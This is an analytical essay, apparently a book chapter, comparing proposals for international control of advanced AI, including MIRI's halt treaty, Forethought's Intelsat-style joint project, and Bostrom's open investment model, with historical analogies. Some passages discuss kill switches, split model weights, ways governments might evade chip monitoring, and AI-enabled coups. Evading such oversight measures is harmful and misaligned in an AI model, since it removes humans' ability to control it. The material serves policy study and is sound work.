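Amodei's pacing plan would leave companies and national regulators in control of AI. Since 2023, others have proposed giving some control to an international body. The mildest proposals would let it inspect AI projects and set standards for them. Stronger ones would use a treaty to halt the most advanced work, and a few would allow only a single international project to build AGI.

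### Inspection and standards

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of ability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests, and the agency could restrict how the developer released its system. Individual countries would still decide other questions, such as what a chatbot may say.

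That August, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues published a more detailed scheme, modelled partly on ICAO. Their international organization would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organization would check only that the government was doing this properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Governments already back ICAO's standards with a similar threat to close their airports to flights from countries that violate them.

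Such an organization would have little power to abuse, since governments would keep control of lawmaking and policing. But the threat of exclusion works only on countries that depend on trade with the others. New Zealand would find it very hard to stay uncertified, but the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most advanced models, might be able to.

### A halt by treaty

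The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has studied the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. It thinks no inspector could certify an advanced AI system as safe, because nobody yet knows how to make one safe. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI staff members Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to prevent this.

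The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running continuously would take two years to reach the upper limit.

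Limits on chips would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, the two-year job would take 27 days after three more years of research. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 such researchers.

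The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, to which they could later admit other countries. The Council would make all its decisions by consensus. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, so a Brazilian university without an exemption could not train its model if either refused. The Council could also amend the treaty, while other members could only make recommendations.

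If China suspected a secret training run in Nevada, it could request a short-notice inspection, but the United States could veto the request in the Council. China would then have to rely on its spies and on routine monitoring of declared sites. If it found credible evidence, the treaty would allow it, without the Council's permission, to impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. As Henry Wallace argued about the Baruch Plan, a veto does not stop other countries from acting. The Council's veto would, however, protect powerful countries from penalties. For example, if the United States bombed a data centre in a third country by mistake, the Council could condemn the attack only if the United States agreed.

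The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until researchers have had years of success in solving the problems of controlling AI, which could take decades. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large clusters of chips, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

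### One project for everyone

The *Multinational AGI Consortium*, a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes further than a halt. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced projects, allow narrower AI to continue and share the benefits of the consortium's work. The proposal leaves aside the hardest parts, which are how to persuade governments to accept the ban and what laws would enforce it.

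Miotti later founded ControlAI, a campaign group in London. In October 2024 it published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. National regulators would license the more powerful systems, an international commission would set limits, and a tribunal would hear disputes. Meanwhile, a joint laboratory would do research for the member countries.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group named after the American plan of 1946, wants a global authority over the most dangerous AI. It wants governments to write the treaty in an assembly where no country has a veto. No single government could then stop the drafting, but one that disliked the treaty could still refuse to sign it.

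Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most detailed plan for a joint project. It takes its structure from Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The table compares the plan with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who inspects | Who enforces | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
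| Trager's certification body | Member governments | National regulators, whom the body checks | Members, by refusing trade | Permanent |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | A technical body and both countries' inspectors | Any member, by force if necessary | When superintelligence can be built safely |
| *A Narrow Path* | An international commission | The commission and national regulators | Mainly national governments | After 20 years, if it is safe to go on |
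| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states | Member states | Members, by banning rival projects | With safe AI that members share |
| "Intelsat for AGI" by Forethought | A board with weighted votes | The project | Members, by cutting off AI trade | Renegotiation within five years of AGI, or in 2045 |

### Nine founders

Forethought's project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to producing advanced chips. Other countries and large companies could buy shares. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though it makes most of the best chips, so that China might be willing to join as an ordinary member.

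Members could not train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft because the project aims to build superintelligence under joint control rather than prevent it. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Forethought hopes this would put the project far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. It would also bring AGI sooner, a drawback Forethought accepts in return for more control.

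Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they stopped training the most advanced models. These countries would receive some of the profits, limited access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude countries not in good standing from all trade in AI.

The founders have fewer than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of humanity but doubts that the United States would accept anything more representative. In its note on world government, it also prefers fixed voting shares to one vote per person, because a country with AGI might be able to create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone else.

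The United States could probably build AGI without the other founders, so it would need a reason to join. Forethought thinks it would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But if the United States accepted the plan because of such a threat, it would have less reason to honour the plan once it had enough chips.

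### Who could act alone?

Forethought divides ownership of the project into 100 points. The United States gets 52, the other eight founders split 15, countries in good standing get 10, and the remaining 23 are for sale. Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone, and it could block any decision.

Major decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to release a model and how to amend the treaty. In Forethought's summary of the plan, these need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. The United States would need five of the other eight. If those eight held equal shares, five of them would add about 9 percentage points of the vote, bringing the total to 61, still about 6 short of two thirds.

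But companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought all 23 points on sale, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American 52 would make up 68 per cent of them, just over two thirds. The 10 points for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of full membership. In that case, the United States would have two thirds of the vote once companies had bought only 12 points.

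The requirement that six founders agree would then be the only check on American power, and Forethought's draft treaty omits it. Under the draft, the United States might be able to rewrite the treaty without anyone else's consent. If votes were instead counted against all 100 points, and neither companies nor outsiders could vote, the founders would together have 67 points and need 66⅔, so any founder with more than a third of a point could block a major decision.

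Intelsat's 1964 founding agreement had a better rule. An important decision needed the support of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 points (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The United States therefore always needed other members' support, however large its share became. Forethought could close the gap in its plan by adopting this rule or by restoring the agreement of six founders to the treaty.

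### Split weights and kill switches

Votes would mean little if the American government could seize the AI, and Forethought therefore proposes two technical safeguards. One protects the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies the weights can run the system, so the project would encrypt them and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

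*My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a version of the plan posted on a forum, suggests splitting the key using Shamir's secret sharing. Each founder receives one point on a curve, and the key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. If the curve were a straight line, two points would be enough to find the key, but one would leave every value possible. With a more complicated curve, six points give the key and five reveal nothing about it.

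This works better for stored weights than for weights in use, because a data centre has to unlock a model to run or improve it, and people who control the building might then copy it. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

The other safeguard is a set of kill switches that would let the founders shut down the data centres. If each founder could use them alone, New Zealand could stop the world's leading AI project during an unrelated dispute. Requiring several founders to act together avoids this. For example, nine governments could each send a coded message every day to the data centres, which would run only if at least four arrived. At least six governments would then have to withhold their messages to stop the project.

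The forum version admits that the United States might refuse to allow such switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The switches might also fail. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring, and a government with soldiers and engineers inside the building would have an even better chance of disabling a switch.

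### How Intelsat's interim agreement ended

Forethought's project would begin under an interim arrangement. Its members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will design a better system once they have had time to think and AI to help them. The members would have a deadline, unlike H. G. Wells's air dictators, but the draft treaty does not specify what would happen if they missed it.

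Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to build a satellite network with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in the developing world. The United States and its allies signed the interim agreement for the network, called Intelsat, in August 1964. Comsat managed the network and cast the American vote, which started at about 60 per cent of the total and could not fall below half.

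The other members accepted this because the United States promised to renegotiate. A report on permanent arrangements was due by 1 January 1969, and the members hoped to have new rules in force a year later. But Article XV kept the interim rules in force until new ones replaced them, so a delay would prolong American control. COMSAT (1969) noted in a draft for the American delegation that the agreement also had no provision for members that did not want to continue.

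The first American chairman expected the talks to finish in a single conference, but they took 27 months, according to his eventual successor, Abbott Washburn, in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Washburn recalled that the central issue was how far to turn an American-dominated body into an international one. France was the most difficult negotiator. Japan and Australia produced the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

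The new rules took power away from the United States. INTELSAT (2021) reproduces the text, which capped any member's share at 40 per cent of the board's votes. A major decision needed the support of at least four governors with two thirds of the votes between them, so the United States needed at least three allies to pass one. It could not block a decision alone either, because a measure could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. Comsat remained manager only until 1979.

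Intelsat shows that a dominant country can promise to give up power and later do it, but the circumstances were favourable. The Americans expected their technical lead to shrink, so they traded future influence they thought they would lose anyway for control while the important early choices were being made. They also needed other countries to build ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. Forethought admits that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead in AI is growing.

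The other members could also threaten to leave. In the early 1970s, France and West Germany were building their own communications satellite, Symphonie. The United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially, which helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane. The 1973 agreement let members set up regional networks after consulting Intelsat, whose objections would not be binding. Members of Forethought's project would have promised not to train rival models, so they would have no comparable alternative.

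A three-year delay did little harm in satellite communications, but during an intelligence explosion it could leave the other founders with nothing to bargain with. The shared kill switch could help, since the founders could stop sending their messages if the deadline passed without a new agreement. This would put pressure on the United States only if the switches still worked and the founders were willing to halt a project they might depend on by then.

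The Forethought author has become less sure that the world needs an international project at all. According to the forum version, he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion will be modest and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

### World government, democracy and resilience

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, warned in 2025 that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government. In an interview with *The New York Times* and in lectures in San Francisco, he put this in biblical terms, suggesting that the Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising peace and safety. He gave MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person he meant, and recalled the atomic scientists' slogan "One World or None".

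Thiel's warning does not depend on his theology. An authority that exists to prevent a disaster has a reason to keep people afraid of that disaster, and can take credit whenever it doesn't happen. This criticism applies especially to MIRI's treaty, because it would last indefinitely and require governments to watch researchers. It applies much less to Trager's organization, which could not arrest or bomb anyone. Ross Douthat, who interviewed Thiel, pointed out that a world tyrant would find Palantir's surveillance technology useful.

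Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could help authoritarian governments. They reply that the current race is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence, with hardly any public oversight. This is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is many decades away or impossible, people would give up freedom to avoid a danger they did not face.

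The left-wing British writer Kenan Malik sees a fear of democracy in the debate. He argued in *The Observer* in 2023 that AI is dangerous mainly because a few people already hold too much power and can use technology to keep it. Handing the technology to a small group of experts or officials would not solve that problem. None of the proposals for a halt or a joint project includes an elected world assembly like the one the federalists wanted. Under MIRI's treaty, half of the initial Council would represent a government that holds no competitive national elections.

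Supporters can answer that voters are more cautious than the AI companies. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, commissioned a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. People who want caution may not want a foreign inspector or a secretive council to impose it. But elected governments could ratify a treaty and later withdraw from it, whereas the public has no vote on what AI companies build.

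Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that central control could make the world less safe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, giving people time to adapt. Keeping AI in a few hands would require drastic enforcement as training becomes cheaper. A society that relied on a few licensed systems would also be fragile, because one flaw could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, meaning many defences that still work if dangerous AI gets out. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

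Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper than the defences against them. Attackers may also be ahead for a time, even where defenders can eventually win. The two sides disagree mainly about whether society could recover from its first serious failure. If it could, resilience would be the better policy, because people could learn from each accident and there would be no central authority to abuse its power. If a single superintelligent system could defeat every defence, resilience would come too late. Better filters and faster vaccine production would help in either case, and neither requires a world authority.

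### Shares instead of treaties

Nick Bostrom, who made the case for a singleton two decades ago, has since proposed a less centralized way to reach AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggested leaving development to one or more companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The country where a company is based would regulate it and could stop it from releasing unsafe products. Bostrom offers the model for the period before superintelligence and leaves later arrangements open.

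Bostrom's main argument is that property law already exists and powerful people want to protect it. If wealthy investors and pension funds in many countries owned part of an AGI company, they would all resist an attempt to seize it. Rival governments could buy a share of the profits instead of racing or sabotaging the company. A company could also start at once, while a treaty might take years. Forethought's project would need enormous sums from governments, but private investors could pay for much of Bostrom's.

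Bostrom also claims that the model would be fairer than an American national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's company shares is 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score 0.96.

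Those figures are a better guide to ownership than to control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special founders' shares carry 1,000. If one share in a hundred were special, its owner would have 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91 per cent. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely spread, but his model does not guarantee this. In one version, the government would help a single company to buy or hold back its competitors, which would concentrate nearly as much power as a joint project would.

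Property rights may not protect foreign shareholders in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. A government that thought its survival depended on an AGI company might take similar action against foreign shareholders. Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres abroad and giving other countries a shared kill switch, so his plan would depend on some of the same untested safeguards as Forethought's. He accepts that other countries might prefer an Intelsat model, because a government-run project could seem more legitimate and the United States would not tax their profits.

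### What exists now

The bodies that governments have created are much weaker than those in any of these proposals. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientific experts to review evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can talk. Government institutes from several countries, including Britain's AI Security Institute, compare their methods for testing models. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but its members do not have to apply it to national security.

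China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, saying that AI should not be reserved for a few countries and companies. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding treaty of the organization, which is based in Shanghai. Its emphasis on access gives developing countries a reason to join that MIRI's treaty lacks, but the organization is meant to spread AI, not to halt it.

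"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter by AI company employees, came closer to the idea of a halt. Its signatories wanted countries to be able to check on one another's automated AI research but did not ask for a world authority or an immediate pause. The declaration that Finland and Norway led at the United Nations in September did not provide for inspectors.

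## How far the historical comparison holds

Howard Scott's Continental Control and the proposed atomic authority would both have depended on human engineers, officials and inspectors, who could learn only so much and could refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over their work, it may remove some of the obstacles to central authority and some of the protections against it.

### What planners can know

Friedrich Hayek thought central planners would fail because the most useful knowledge is local and soon out of date. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection in two ways. It can turn what a local manager knows into data that headquarters can copy, and it can process far more of that data than any group of people can. In the 1980s, software at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters already set when shops mixed dough and handed out free samples.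 Walmart's analysts can now learn from sales data what only a shopkeeper used to know, such as how loyal a customer is to peppermint ice cream.

Their model compares a chain in which headquarters owns every shop with one in which each manager owns hers. An owner has more reason to study local tastes, because she keeps some of the benefit if she falls out with headquarters. Headquarters can coordinate the shops, but only those whose information it can process. If the shops are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

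λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of shops, and K is the number headquarters can process. Coordination with other shops makes a manager's extra effort λ times as productive, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. With 100 shops and α at one half, λ has to exceed about 7.6 if headquarters can process only 20 shops. If AI lets it process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.5.

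Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that people at headquarters also have valuable knowledge. A restaurant owner with AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and would then need the chain less. He cites an experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. Whether AI centralizes an economy therefore depends partly on who can use it. An authority that restricted advanced AI to a few licensed projects would make Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction more likely to come true.

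Goldfarb is also wary of drawing conclusions about planned economies from a model of firms. A chain of cafés has one main aim, making money, which headquarters can measure, but a whole society has no such aim. Hayek wrote in 1945 that people use resources for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

AI could try to learn those ends by asking people what they want and watching what they choose. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that unusual preferences will be hard to learn, but expect the cases AI cannot handle to make up a shrinking share of the economy. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* objects that some preferences do not exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered they wanted one. Boettke and Giguère,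 in *Markets and Machines*, similarly say that prices result from buying and selling, so a planner cannot collect them beforehand.

The Walkman's success shows that surveys can mislead, but it doesn't show that no AI could have predicted it. A planner with good judgement could also try new products. But if a planning board had rejected the Walkman, nobody could have made it, whereas in a market one of Sony's rivals could have launched something similar.

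Even a planner who knew exactly what everyone wanted would have to decide whose wishes come first, as the technocrats' Continental Control would have had to. People may also mislead the planner, and Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, thinks AI will not remove this problem. For example, a factory manager who wants more tin has good reason to exaggerate how much the factory needs.

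Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with markets in a simulated economy of 150 industries. The simulation scored each system on unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, and lower scores were better. The planner had only imperfect information about demand, yet it averaged about 0.10, against 0.31 for a simple market and 0.27 for an improved one. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. The planner used a full table of the materials each industry needed, while the market's firms did not. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of industries had no firms. The simulation also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, which excludes the danger that worried Hayek most in *The Road to Serfdom*.

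Most proposals for an AI authority would not have it plan an economy, so Hayek's knowledge problem applies to them less directly. City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* nevertheless extends the argument to safety policy. A body that tests AI systems needs to know what they can do, and users often find abilities and faults that developers missed. This is a reason to let many people test a system, but not to leave it untested. The knowledge problem would apply fully if a joint AGI project automated most of the economy, because its board would then have to choose among everyone's aims.

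### When people refuse

In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers went on strike across Germany. He gave up within five days.

Most Soviet engineers and Vichy officials obeyed their rulers, so refusal to follow orders was never a reliable protection. But even dictators needed enough people willing to obey them, and AI-enabled coups would remove that limit.

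People also differ in whether they refuse orders. If a general gives an illegal order to 1,000 soldiers, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing, about 100 will probably refuse. A thousand copies of the same AI model are likely to respond alike, so nearly all would obey or nearly all would refuse. A model that reliably followed the law might be a better protection than an army of conscripts, but anyone who controlled its training could remove that protection from every copy at once.

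Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, doubt that even AGI would bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, rulers will still need officials they cannot fully control. People will also keep repairing data centres and power stations until robots can do so, and those workers could strike. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to raise productivity but warns that it may concentrate power worldwide and undermine political institutions unless people strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. For example, a town council with its own staff and budget can resist a national government in ways an isolated citizen cannot.

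Most of the historical projects that reached governments failed because states, rather than individuals, refused to go along. The Soviet Union would not let foreigners run its atomic plants, and the French National Assembly rejected a common European army. AI does not remove this check in the same way, because a parliament can still vote against a treaty however much of the government's work machines do. The check would last until one country could overpower the others or do without them. A ruler might therefore escape his own officials' control well before he could ignore other countries, though a fast intelligence explosion could remove both checks at almost the same time.

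### What inspectors can see

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan relied on the fact that nobody could make an atomic bomb without uranium. AI also needs a scarce physical input, advanced chips, but Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear technology is easier to verify, partly because controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts fewer other industries.

| | Atomic weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium | Advanced chips |
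| Large sites | Mines, reactors and separation plants | Data centres |
| Evidence visible from abroad | Nuclear tests | Buildings and power lines, but not what the chips are doing |
| Civilian uses at the time | Few | Very many |
| Finished product | A bomb containing material that inspectors can weigh | A file that people can copy |
| Effect of better methods | A bomb still needs kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium | The same ability needs fewer chips |

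Big AI projects are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Inspectors who know where the chips are could also check samples of them. Suppose a country secretly uses 1 per cent of its declared chips for a banned training run, and inspectors can tell what any chip has been used for. If they check 300 declared chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run. They would find nothing if the country used only undeclared chips.

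Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six ways to check compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One uses security features built into chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues thought governments could eventually verify rules on projects using thousands of advanced chips, because one method might catch what another missed. But some of the devices did not yet exist, and nobody had tested others against a government determined to cheat.

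Algorithms are much harder to inspect, and better ones may let a project that once filled a data centre fit into an ordinary office building. Disarmament is also harder to prove for AI than for nuclear weapons. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled six atomic bombs, the International Atomic Energy Agency could compare the country's stock of enriched uranium with the records of the plant that made it. A government that deleted an AI model could offer no equivalent proof, because a copy might fit on a few hard drives. It would need many chips to make much use of that copy, however, so controls on chips would still have some value.

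Better instruments would not have been enough to save the atomic talks, because Stalin also feared what foreign inspectors would learn. AI might reduce this problem. Two governments could let an AI system examine a data centre's records, have it report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then erase the system. Each government would first need to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

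Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that affect enforcement. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear research, while private companies lead in AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in a Stanford University index. Governments that signed an AI treaty would therefore have to control powerful companies that had not signed it. The danger is also less obvious, since AI has had no event like Hiroshima to persuade doubters. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI research was much more open than atomic research had been. That difference has since narrowed, because the leading companies now keep many of their methods and some of their best models secret.

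### Months instead of years

Leads in AI have been much shorter than the four-year American lead in atomic bombs. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The longest lead Anthropic hopes for, 24 months, would be half as long as the atomic monopoly.

A short lead in AI could still be worth more than a long lead in bombs. The American stockpile grew slowly after Hiroshima, but a company that has trained a model can immediately run as many copies as its chips allow. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack. The Soviet Union did not have to match every American bomb to deter an attack. There is no obvious point at which more AI stops helping, so a country that reached its rival's present level in seven months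 might still be seven months behind. That might not matter much, though, if its nuclear missiles could still deter the leader.

Short leads leave little time for diplomacy. The 1946 atomic talks reached deadlock after about six months, and the talks on a permanent Intelsat agreement took 27 months. If companies produced a much stronger model every 90 days, nine generations would appear during talks as long as Intelsat's, and the resulting treaty might cover systems that nobody used any longer.

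On the other hand, a small gap could make a treaty easier to reach, because neither side would have a monopoly to protect. If American officials expect China to catch up within a year, they have a reason to bargain now, as their predecessors did over Intelsat. They have less reason if they think an intelligence explosion will come first and make their lead permanent.

### One institution or many

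Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in institutions that have operated, mainly those for trade and the environment. They define centralization as the extent to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Their examples therefore involve much less centralization than a world monopoly on AGI would, but they show how international bodies have behaved.

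A central body can have great authority. The World Trade Organization has so much that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental treaties have no comparable centre and sometimes conflict. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of HFCs, chemicals that turned out to be a serious cause of global warming, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on a correction. A central body can also avoid duplicate work and save poorer countries the cost of sending experts to many meetings.

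Central bodies are often slow to create and change. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Once a central body exists, lobbyists need to influence only one institution, and if it fails, every issue it covers suffers at once. A weak body might also survive and block better ones. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that dispersed institutions favour powerful countries and companies, which can afford to send people to every meeting while others cannot.

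Countries founding an institution must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. ICAO's founders made a similar choice for civil aviation, while the Baruch Plan demanded far more and did not win Soviet support. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project is meant to avoid this choice by giving strict duties to nine founders and lighter ones to everyone else.

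When there are several institutions, governments can choose the one that suits them. Richer countries moved intellectual property out of a UN trade body and eventually into the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines left stalled talks and obtained a ban elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues do not think history shows whether having this choice helps overall.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central institution could be valuable, but a badly designed one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest expiry dates, regular renegotiation and separate parts that members can add later. These are sensible protections against an institution becoming outdated, but they would be much weaker against one that controlled superintelligence, because such an institution might be able to ignore its expiry date. They also warn that the underlying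 problem may be rivalry between states, which a new institution would not remove.

### What failures can prove

Governments never adopted most of the schemes of 1919–1950, so the schemes provide little evidence about how central authority works. Even the number of failures is a poor guide to how often such schemes fail, because a dramatic failure is more likely to become famous than a dull success. The Universal Postal Union has set rules for international mail since 1874, but few people write books about it. Suppose governments considered 100 international schemes and 40 worked. If historians remembered 30 of the 60 failures but only five of the successes, the failure rate would appear to be 86 per cent instead of 60. Forgetting the many plans that never found a supporter has the opposite effect.

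The same Soviet–American rivalry stopped international control of atomic energy, the United Nations air contingents and world federation. Treating these famous failures as three independent experiments would be a mistake, because that rivalry may explain most of what happened in all three.

The choice of cases can also determine the lesson. *Silicon Sovereigns* criticizes the technology-policy researcher Verity Harding for basing her hopes for public control of AI on the space race, in vitro fertilization and the early internet. It suggests limits on weapons of mass destruction, or public utilities such as water and electricity, as better examples. A critic of central control who relies on Howard Scott and the League of Nations is open to the same complaint. A study of air traffic rules, or of the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, would make international expertise look far more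 successful, though neither required countries to give up their main weapons.

The failures of central authority also have to be compared with what happened without it. Sovereign states fought a second world war that killed at least 50 million people. The nuclear arms race then produced about 70,000 warheads by 1986. Almost every major government joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, but the convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined but secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its laboratories and killed more than 60 people. Goldfarb thinks AI might spread power more widely, but warns that this could also put cyberattacks and advanced weapons within reach of more people.

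Critics of the Baruch Plan can fairly point out that the arms race ended without a nuclear war even though there was no atomic authority, but that may have been luck. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, historians might not be around to study it, so the surviving record may make dispersed power look safer than it was.
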